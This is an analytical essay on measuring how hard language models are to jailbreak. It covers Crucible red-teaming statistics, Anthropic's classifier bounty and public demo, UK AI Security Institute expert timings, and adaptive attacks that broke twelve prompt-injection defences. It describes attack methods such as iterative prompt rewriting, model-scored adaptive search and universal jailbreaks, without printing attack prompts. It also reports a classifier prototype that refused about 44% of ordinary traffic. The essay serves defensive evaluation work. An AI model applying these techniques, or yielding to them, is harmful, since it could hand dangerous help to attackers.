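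Several of these tests raise the question of whether the hazard falls over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an automated attacker called TAP, which rewrites its prompt in steps. Of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step. The study concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns, which is useful to an attacker with a limited budget. But a drop in successes doesn't by itself show that the hazard falls, because successes become rarer even under a constant hazard as fewer attempts remain. To find the hazard at each step, a tester must divide the successes at that step by the attempts still unsuccessful before it, but the study divides by all attempts.

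Like its success rate per query, a group's hazard can fall because the fastest attackers finish first. Suppose half of the attackers have a 10% chance of success each minute and half have a 0.1% chance. The group's hazard starts at about 5% and drops to about 0.1% within an hour. The end of the curve then depends on the few slowest attackers, just as it depends on the few hardest requests when the list of requests is short. In *Escaping Alignment*, the hardest prompt began to dominate the curve later when the set of prompts was larger. With 30 attackers, the last part of the curve may depend on one or two people.

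### Half the attackers succeed, but 2% of the queries do

A much larger record of people attacking language models comes from Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode. In its challenges, players try to get a language model to reveal a secret, produce a set phrase or misuse the tools connected to it. They can type messages into a chat page or send them from a program. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over the 400 days to March 2025.

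Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but 48.79% of user-challenge pairs (all of one person's attempts at one challenge) ended in a solve. Of all users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, which drew 55,201 attempts. The median user made 18 attempts in total, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the dataset. The overall success rate per attempt therefore mostly reflects a few very persistent users and hard challenges.

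Users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't. Mulla and colleagues suggest that successful users found good strategies sooner. That may be true, but there would be a gap even if all users were equally skilled. If everyone had the same 1.15% chance of success each minute and quit after an hour, half would succeed. The median time would be 25 minutes for those who succeeded and 60 minutes for those who didn't. The true median time to a jailbreak would also be 60 minutes, more than twice the median for successful attempts.

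For the same reason, 22 minutes isn't the typical time to solve a Crucible challenge, since people had solved only about a quarter of the pairs by then. A Kaplan-Meier curve would give a better estimate. The platform has the timestamps to draw one, but the study doesn't include it.

### Why automation looks both better and slower

Users automated at least part of the attack in 347 pairs, about 5% of the total. These pairs ended in a solve 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for purely manual ones. The success rate was 76.9% for fully automated attacks and 63.1% for those that combined automated and manual work.

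Automation looks much worse when measured by queries than by success rate. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These can't be per-session averages, because the 868 automated sessions they count would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the dataset. If the averages are per user-challenge pair, they match the total almost exactly. On that reading, automated pairs produced about three quarters of all attempts and needed about 680 attempts per solve, while manual pairs needed about 17. Automation then solved about 1.5 times as large a share of its pairs as manual work did, but used about 40 times as many queries per solve.

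Neither comparison shows what would happen if a given person switched to automation, because the two groups differ in other ways:

- **Persistence.** One automated session is enough to put a pair in the automated group. Somebody who keeps returning to a challenge has more chances to start using a program and more chances to solve it.
- **Labels.** The sorting began with a rule that a session with at most ten requests is manual and one with more than 1,000 is automated, and the number of requests was also the strongest signal in the next stage. A program that succeeded on its fifth request would probably count as a person.
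- **Difficulty.** As Mulla and colleagues point out, nobody writes a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. People automate when a challenge resists them.

The last two would make manual solves look fast even if automation saved everyone time. Random assignment, which Redwood Research used for its classifiers, would remove much of this problem.

### Solve times that don't agree

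Mulla and colleagues report that manual solves were about 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but the medians they give, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of 7.7. These medians also don't fit the overall median of 22 minutes, because the median of two groups combined must lie between their separate medians. The overall figure may use a different definition of time, but they don't mention one.

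The study refers to a table for these medians, but the table contains averages in hours. For two challenges that the text discusses, it gives quite different results:

| Challenge | Times in the text | Averages in the table |
|---|---|---|
| popcorn | 167 minutes manual, 82 automated | No manual solves, 77.2 hours automated |
| whatistheflag4 | 3.9 minutes manual, 25.8 automated | 321.4 hours manual, 0.6 automated |

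A few people returning weeks later could explain why whatistheflag4 has a short median solve time and a very long average. But popcorn should not have a manual solve time at all if nobody solved it manually.

Some of the hours are also impossible given the study's own dates. The table gives 7,512.7 hours, or 313 days, for automated solves of a challenge called brig1, but the list of models shows that this challenge opened on September 24, 2024, 178 days before the data end. Two other challenges that opened the same day have automated averages of more than 5,000 hours, also longer than they had been open. These figures would be possible if the column were in minutes, but that is a guess.

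The remaining evidence weakly supports the claim that manual solves are faster. They have the shorter average time in 18 of the 27 challenges that people solved both ways, but several of the automated averages are based on only one or two solves. The figure of 5.2 is best ignored. The counts are more reliable, since the solves and users in the table give the reported 48.79%.

### Sleep, quitting and parallel attacks

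Crucible's solve times run from a user's first submission to the successful one, including every break. Mulla and colleagues defend this because people also think away from the keyboard, but the breaks also include sleep and work. The problem becomes serious when these times are compared with those of machines. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on 70 Crucible challenges and found them more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard ones. On a challenge called turtle, the human average was 1,296.5 hours, compared with 8.9 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

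The human time on turtle, 1,296.5 hours, is 54 days. If people had worked on it for an hour a day, the ratio of human to agent time would fall from about 8,700 to about 360. The agent's time of 8.9 minutes is also too low, because it leaves out the nine runs out of ten that failed. Dawson and colleagues are surely right that agents can be much faster than people on challenges the agents can solve, but we can't tell from these figures how much faster.

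Testers can exclude breaks by counting only active time. Redwood Research's clock stopped after five idle minutes, and Mulla and colleagues use the same gap to divide attempts into sessions. But a cutoff like this also excludes some of the attacker's thinking, which is part of the reason to measure time at all. If an attacker goes for a walk and returns with a good idea, the useful work done on the walk isn't counted. Self-reports can include it, and Cunningham and colleagues use them to estimate the hours spent on universal jailbreaks, but people remember their hours imperfectly. Testers can at least publish both elapsed and active time, since the true effort usually lies between them.

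Quitting is a harder problem because the Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that people who give up have the same prospects as those who continue, and real attackers often give up because they are getting nowhere. The share of the five attackers who succeed within an hour is 60% if Ben, who quit at minute 20, would never have succeeded, and 80% if he was one minute away from success. The estimate of 73% therefore depends on an assumption that we can't test with the data. The range is tolerable with two quitters, but in Crucible about half of the pairs ended without a solve, so the range could be much wider there.

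Davidov and colleagues avoid this by deciding how many replies to sample before they see any of them. A tester can do something similar with people by paying them for a fixed session, so that they stop when time runs out rather than when they get frustrated. This works for contractors, but volunteers in a game or a bounty can leave whenever they like, so their times need a range like the one for Ben rather than a single curve.

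Timing a program raises a different difficulty, because programs can run in parallel. If one copy has a constant hazard and needs 100 minutes on average, 100 independent copies will find a first jailbreak in about one minute. The model is no weaker and the total work is the same, so elapsed time mostly measures how many computers the attacker can afford. People can divide the work too. If the five invented attackers had started together, their first success would have come after 10 minutes, or 50 minutes of combined work. Total time is the fairer figure for a group, while for a program it is better to report the amount of computing used alongside the elapsed time.

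## The case for measuring the effort behind a universal jailbreak

The time to a first jailbreak measures how long it takes to get one harmful answer, but the misuse that developers fear most requires far more than one. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which make a guarded model behave almost as if it had no safeguards. The corresponding measure is how much skilled work it takes to find one.

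### Why one answer isn't enough

Sharma and colleagues argue that a model can give a novice the abilities of an expert only if its answers are reliable, detailed and available for the vast majority of the novice's questions. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, while a single lapse is neither reliable nor broad enough.

They illustrate this with a process of N steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% comes from the best participant in Anthropic's bug bounty, who got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If partial information is useless, the chance of completing every step is 0.6^N, which is 7.8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can complete every step, however many there are.

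Sharma and colleagues call this an illustration and point out that it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It also gives the attacker only one try per step. With three independent tries, the chance of success rises from 60% to 94% for each step and from 0.6% to 52% for all ten. But to use the extra tries, the attacker has to recognise a bad answer, and a novice often can't. The argument is therefore strong for novices but much weaker for trained chemists.

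### Grading ten answers at once

A tester looking for universal jailbreaks must set two thresholds, one for the number of questions answered and one for the detail in each answer. In Anthropic's tests, an answer has half detail if it reaches half of an unguarded model's rubric score, and full detail if it comes close to that score. Comparing answers with the unguarded model's avoids crediting the safeguards for questions that the model can't answer well anyway.

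Success rates should also be compared with those on an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the queries from their bounty and sent them to versions of the model with different safeguards. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% of the queries succeeded, compared with 14% with refusal training alone. Only 16% succeeded on a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. The baseline for the 0.5% is therefore 16% rather than 100%.

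A detailed answer can still be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An answer that would fail in a laboratory could still score highly on a rubric based on key phrases.

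Participants also learned to exploit the grader. Sharma and colleagues report that many of the highest-scoring answers in the bounty earned points through sheer length and were much less useful than their scores suggest. These inflated scores make the safeguards look weaker than they were.

### A bounty without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the bounty, including academics, professional red-teamers and some newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The participants had two months and a description of the system's design. For most of the programme they could resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

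Participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total. Nobody answered all ten questions with a single method, even at half detail. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at half detail, but none had answers to more than five at full detail. Combining all of a participant's reports raised the best result at full detail to six.

Anthropic usually says the red teaming took over 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into short time slots and counting the slots in which each person was active. They then calibrated the result against hours that participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious figure near the low end. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the whole estimate.

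The result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. One report also appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, until Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had deployed the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues left that report out because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the deployment fault just as well. Cunningham and colleagues later reached the same conclusion and now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

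### The public demo

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded model. Participants had a week to get through eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, cleared them all in the last two days.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025) counts only one of the four participants who passed as having used a universal jailbreak. A second participant's method was borderline, because they had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the attack for some of the others. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal. A count of people who passed would therefore be four times the count of universal jailbreaks.

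| | Bounty | Demo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Feedback | One retry after a report | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Answered every question | Nobody with one method | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The bounty and the demo also tested different systems. The bounty used a prototype that Anthropic had tuned for robustness almost regardless of how often it refused requests. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had an updated version that focused on chemical weapons and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that the demo used this version, but the timing and subject fit. If it did, the demo is a better guide than the bounty to the robustness of a usable product.

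One universal jailbreak is thin evidence that the updated system was weaker. The demo accounts for 44% of the combined hours, so if both systems were equally strong and every hour of work had the same chance of success, there was a 44% chance that a single universal jailbreak would turn up there. Anthropic itself has blurred the distinction between the two tests. A later summary mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, and this seems to refer to the demo.

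The number of participants is also unclear, because Anthropic gives 339 both as the number of people who attacked the system and as the number who passed the first level. If that figure excludes people who failed the first level, the true number of attackers was higher and the share who succeeded was lower.

Before the demo, Anthropic tested the updated classifiers with a large set of synthetic attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without classifiers, and no single type of attack got answers to all ten questions on the list. In the demo, people found a universal jailbreak within a week. The success rate of the synthetic attacks was a poor predictor of this, which supports testing for universal jailbreaks directly.

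### Discovery rates for the next generation

Cunningham and colleagues used the same approach to compare four systems. Paid participants tested each system with eight questions. The first system is their version of the original design, and the last is the one they built for production. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of the eight questions at half detail.

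| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 at half detail, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 at half detail, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | None at full detail |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | None at half detail |

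The trend is encouraging but rests on few successes. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none, so the production system's single vulnerability could be luck. The combined results for the three newer systems are more convincing, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about one time in 20.

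For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer systems may resist jailbreaks better than the rates suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues are mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, but they rank the systems by discovery rate per query. They explain that the amount of testing varied and that other measures would depend on it more heavily. However, the number of queries is a poor measure of human work here. On the production system, participants sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Some must have been using programs, which can lower the discovery rate by sending many useless queries.

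Measuring effort in hours raises a different problem, because the result depends on whose hours are counted. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the production system reported spending 30 hours on it, while the whole group spent 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who failed, as Crucible's median solve time did, so it makes the system look easier to break than it was for most participants. It still accurately describes what one capable person needed.

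### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks, double the $25,000 it offered in its 2025 bounty for GPT-5.

An unclaimed reward would be informative if OpenAI also published how many people had tried and for how long. Neither announcement gives these figures or mentions any winners, and participants in the 2025 bounty had to keep their findings confidential. The higher reward could mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, but it could equally mean that OpenAI wanted more applicants or that $25,000 was too little for experts with other work.

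The form of a reward also affects effort. In 2025, only the first person to succeed could win the full $25,000. Someone who expected to need 100 hours and feared a rival would need 50 had good reason not to start. Anthropic's bounty paid according to the number of questions answered, which encourages more people to take part but also produces more partial jailbreaks.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

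The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

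In the 10 minutes the first attack took, the red-teamer found and applied a vulnerability that was already public. Someone else had discovered it, and nobody timed that work. The second system required a new vulnerability, so the 40-fold gap compares the time taken to copy a jailbreak with the time taken to invent one. The gap is still useful to a defender because it shows that the public attacks no longer worked, but it doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

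There is also only one recorded time for each system. If both systems were equally strong and the chance of success stayed constant over time, the second time would still be at least 40 times the first in one comparison out of 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But with a constant chance of success for each system, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600.

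When the UK government announced the report, it described the change as an improvement "between model generations". This suggests an old and a new model from the same company, but the Institute does not name the systems or their developers. The Institute also found large differences between systems released at about the same time. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

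The effort a jailbreak takes can depend as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In his talk, Davies describes one model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Quoting only the five hours would give a very misleading picture of that model.

More recently, The Decoder reports, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, probably in the same test.

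The six hours on cyber requests can't be soundly compared with Davies's 10 minutes for subjects outside biology, which would suggest progress, or with the seven hours from the earlier report, which would suggest none. The models, the requests and perhaps the skill of the team had all changed.

### Stronger models without stronger safeguards

The Institute found that a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness, although the 40-fold gap might suggest that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. It used data from a public competition in attacking AI agents, and compared each model's GPQA score with the average success rate of attacks selected from the competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

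Davies attributes the 40-fold gap to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers. This explains how both results can be true. A company that builds a classifier for biological requests can greatly increase the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak in biology. The same classifier does little to block the other requests in a competition, so the average success rate of attacks on the model may hardly change.

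The two results also come from different measures. One is the time an expert took to develop a new attack on a particular system, and the other is the success rate of existing attacks. An expert may need hours to get past a defence that stops all existing attacks, and a model can look weak in a competition because of small lapses that nobody could turn into a universal jailbreak. Expert time on biological requests is the more relevant figure for judging whether a company's spending on biological safeguards has worked.

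### What zero successes can establish

Zero universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

The 95% upper limit is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a result of zero less likely still. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

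λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T.

For 3,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, since the data can't rule out any rate below that limit.

| Test | Hours with no universal jailbreak | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty, cautious figure | 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
| First bounty, mean estimate | 4,720 | One per 1,580 hours |
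| Production system | 1,736 | One per 580 hours |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the production system the strongest they tested, but it has the weakest limit in the table because participants spent the least time on it. This kind of limit depends on the amount of testing as well as the quality of the safeguards. A company that tested for an hour and found nothing could claim only that the rate was below three per hour.

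A rate of one per 1,000 hours is also less reassuring than it sounds. If 1,000 people each spent an hour attacking the model at that rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found a universal jailbreak, and that person could share it with others.

The limit depends on what counts as a success. If Anthropic had counted the report that exploited the deployment fault, one success in 3,000 hours would have raised the upper limit to about one per 630 hours. The definition of "universal" matters even more. Sharma and colleagues require success on the vast majority of questions, but Cunningham and colleagues, who cite them for the definition, write "a majority". Nine of the bounty's reports answered at least seven questions out of ten at half detail. All nine could count under the looser wording, which would raise the observed rate from zero to one per 330 hours.

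### Are the hours interchangeable?

The calculation treats every hour of work as equal, no matter who does it or how long they have already worked. This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose that anyone who works on a system for 60 hours finds one universal jailbreak, and that nobody finds one sooner. Then 100 people who work for 30 hours each will find none in 3,000 hours, while 50 people who work for 60 hours each will find 50 in the same total time.

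Anthropic's tests partly fit this pattern. In the first bounty, active participants averaged 26 hours each by the mean estimate, or 16 by the cautious one. On the later systems, the people who found universal jailbreaks at half detail reported an average of 27 hours for the last-generation system and 100 hours for the exchange classifier. Many of the bounty's participants probably stopped before the point where a universal jailbreak becomes likely.

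The demo is further evidence that early and late hours are not equivalent. All four people who finished did so in the last two of the seven days. If participants had worked equally hard each day and every hour had the same chance of success, this would happen only 0.7% of the time. The late finishes are partly due to the design, since participants had to pass seven levels before they could reach the eighth. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort afterwards. But both explanations also imply that the hours were not equivalent.

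Differences in skill are harder to dismiss. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result would have been a poor predictor of what those experts could do.

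In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the Institute states that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. One of these jailbreaks took them seven hours. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of one per 1,000 hours, unless an expert gets as much done in an hour as others do in well over a hundred, or the system was much weaker than Anthropic's prototype. Since the Institute doesn't name the system, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

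The hours are not interchangeable, so the limit applies only to a similar group of people who divide their time in a similar way. Counting people instead of hours reduces the problem. If none of 183 active participants succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate among people like them is 1.6%. This allows for learning within each person's attempt, but it still depends on how the company chose the participants and how long they were willing to continue.

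### Partial jailbreaks matter too

An obvious objection to this measure is that it ignores partial jailbreaks. A model that answers six out of ten dangerous questions in detail has still done something its developer wanted to prevent, and someone with relevant training may need only one of those answers.

The bounty's results support the objection. Four reports contained answers at half detail to even the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 did for the easiest. So the participants as a group answered all ten, although no single report did. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports because real attackers can combine methods, but they didn't combine reports from different people. Criminals who share their results on a forum would have no reason to keep them separate.

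Sharma and colleagues reply that novices, who gain the most from a model's help, can't tell which partial answers to trust, so a collection of them is worth much less than a reliable method. They add that many of the high-scoring answers scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Both are good reasons to treat ten partial answers from ten people as less serious than a universal jailbreak, but not to treat them as harmless.

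The objection is much stronger for misuse that takes fewer steps. A fraudster who wants one convincing message, or a hacker who lacks one piece of code, can succeed with a narrow jailbreak. For these cases, the time or number of queries to a first success is the better measure. Measuring the effort behind a universal jailbreak suits long and difficult projects, which Anthropic developed its tests for.

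Publishing more of the results would remove much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues report how many questions each attack got the model to answer at two levels of detail, so a reader who cares about partial jailbreaks can count them. A company that reports only "no universal jailbreak found" hides whether the model answered none of the questions or nine out of ten.

### One expert team as the yardstick

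The Institute's timings depend on a small number of people. If its best red-teamer left, the next model might appear safer than it is. If the team became more skilled, a model with improved safeguards might take the same seven hours to jailbreak as an older one. A single team may also have favourite methods, so a model whose developer happened to defend against those would look safer than it is.

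The work an expert does in an hour has also changed. When one system refused to answer, according to The Star, Davies's team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The months spent building such a tool may not appear in the hours recorded for the next model. The team can also have advantages that outsiders lack. OpenAI, for example, gave it access to non-public safeguard prototypes.

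Defenders of the measure can reply that results from a stable team are easier to compare over time than results from a crowd whose members change with every bounty. The time the Institute's experts take is also a conservative estimate of how long a less skilled attacker would be delayed, and even a short delay may have some value. If the experts need seven hours, most novices would need much longer, unless someone publishes the jailbreak. A crowd's failure to find a jailbreak gives no such assurance, because someone who could have found one may not have taken part.

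Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations, including the Institute and its American counterpart, for testing versions of their system. If several such teams reported their hours separately, readers could see how much the result depends on who does the testing. It would help even more if each team also reported its unsuccessful attempts and the time it spent on tools.

FAR.AI instead keeps the attacks constant and estimates their cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions, using requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. The testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of either would cost at least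 $14,000.

That last figure is a censored result, so we can't use it to tell which of the two models is stronger or whether an expert with a new idea would need $15,000 or $1 million. But it allows a fairer comparison between companies than two timings from different years would, and another laboratory with the same attacks could check it.

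## The case against fixed budgets, and the reply that cost matters

Queries, minutes and hours of skilled work all measure how hard a model is to jailbreak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues write that they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They argue that testers should use the strongest attacker available, one who studies the defence, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power.

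### Why the attacker's budget shouldn't matter

The argument comes from computer security. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, a designer assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has enough computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limits. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. But they don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

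Someone who tries a million passwords per second needs up to 58 hours to guess one made of eight random lower-case letters, and up to about 3,000 years to guess one made of twelve. No known safeguard for language models increases an attacker's effort this steeply. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold rise in expert time, which is large for a jailbreaker but tiny by the standards of cryptography.

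Image classifiers provide the main precedent. Researchers found that small alterations to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Leading conferences accepted many defences that later researchers broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Some developers added a second network to detect altered images, but attackers learned to fool both networks at once. Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed. Meaningful protection came only from searching throughout training for new alterations that fooled the classifier, and it covered only the kinds of alteration included in the search.

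Nasr and colleagues think language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Most developers test their defences on old attack prompts, or run a generic attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

To show how misleading such tests can be, they attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For prompt injection, they mainly used a search in which one language model proposed new versions of an attack, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program built on the most promising. For several other defences, they used reinforcement learning, which trained the attacking model on the results of its earlier attempts.

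| Type of defence | Defences | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| Separate filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 95% |
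| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The defences can't be ranked from these figures, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence as its original paper had. In some tests the attacker sought harmful information, while in others the attacker tried to hijack an agent. The figures for the filters also depend on the model behind them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

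AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, gives a fairer comparison because Nasr and colleagues used the same 80 scenarios for several combinations of model and defence. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection.

| Target | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries when search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
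| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

Results from fixed and adaptive attacks are strong evidence against static tests. MetaSecAlign looks seven times safer than the original Llama under the fixed attack, but the adaptive search broke nearly every scenario on both models. GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the fixed attack without any defence.

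It is much weaker evidence against budgets, because the search itself stopped after 800 queries per scenario. With GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate never exceeded 81% under any defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, spent for example on running several searches in parallel, would raise it. That is plausible, but they also report that most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

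The medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, more than half the scenarios survived all 800 queries, so the true median is over 800, not 73.5. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness, but the drop from 75% to 47% of scenarios broken is unlikely to be chance with 80 scenarios. Spotlighting therefore seems useful on GPT-5 Mini, though it made almost no difference on the other three models.

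The results strongly support letting attackers adapt, which is a separate demand from giving them unlimited resources. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence and in 95% with a full description. A tester can tell attackers how a defence works, let them adapt to it and still record how many queries and how much time and effort they use.

### Security as a price

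Most everyday security works because a successful attack would take more time or attempts than the attacker has. A safe only has to resist a drill until the guard arrives, and a short bank PIN is adequate because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses. Nasr and colleagues similarly accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take the results for the 12 defences as evidence that testers should measure cost better. They borrow the idea of a work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. They think defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible.

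They therefore plot success against the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. Three automated attacks on the open model Tulu 3, before its safety training, all reached a 100% success rate within ten steps, so comparing their success rates at ten steps would not show how much their computation differed. The most efficient attack needed about 9 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, and the least efficient needed about 59 trillion.

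Computation is a poor measure of human attackers' effort, though, because it doesn't include their thinking. The amount of computation also depends on the size of the target model. One attack needed 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes up to 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase may therefore come from running a bigger model.

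*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead adjusts the success rate for how much of the budget each attack uses. An immediate success counts as 1, and slower ones count for less, down to 0.8 for a success that uses the entire budget. That maximum discount of a fifth is arbitrary. The value of slowing an attacker down depends on when the attacker would give up, which neither paper estimates.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

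Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to include this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. Theirs concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer plots how many each person gets answered against the hours spent. If a red-teamer does something that would lead to a ban, the account stays open but the developer adds time to the clock. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. The combined curves give E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

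Experts also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours of work, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version. If a novice makes Q requests per hour with the unguarded version, r requests take r/Q hours. Safeguards add E(r) hours to reach the same point:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The yearly risk in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

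where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how many hours people are willing to spend. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the guarded assistant minus R without any assistant. (The paper's formula for the second quantity contains the curve for the unguarded assistant, which must be a misprint.)

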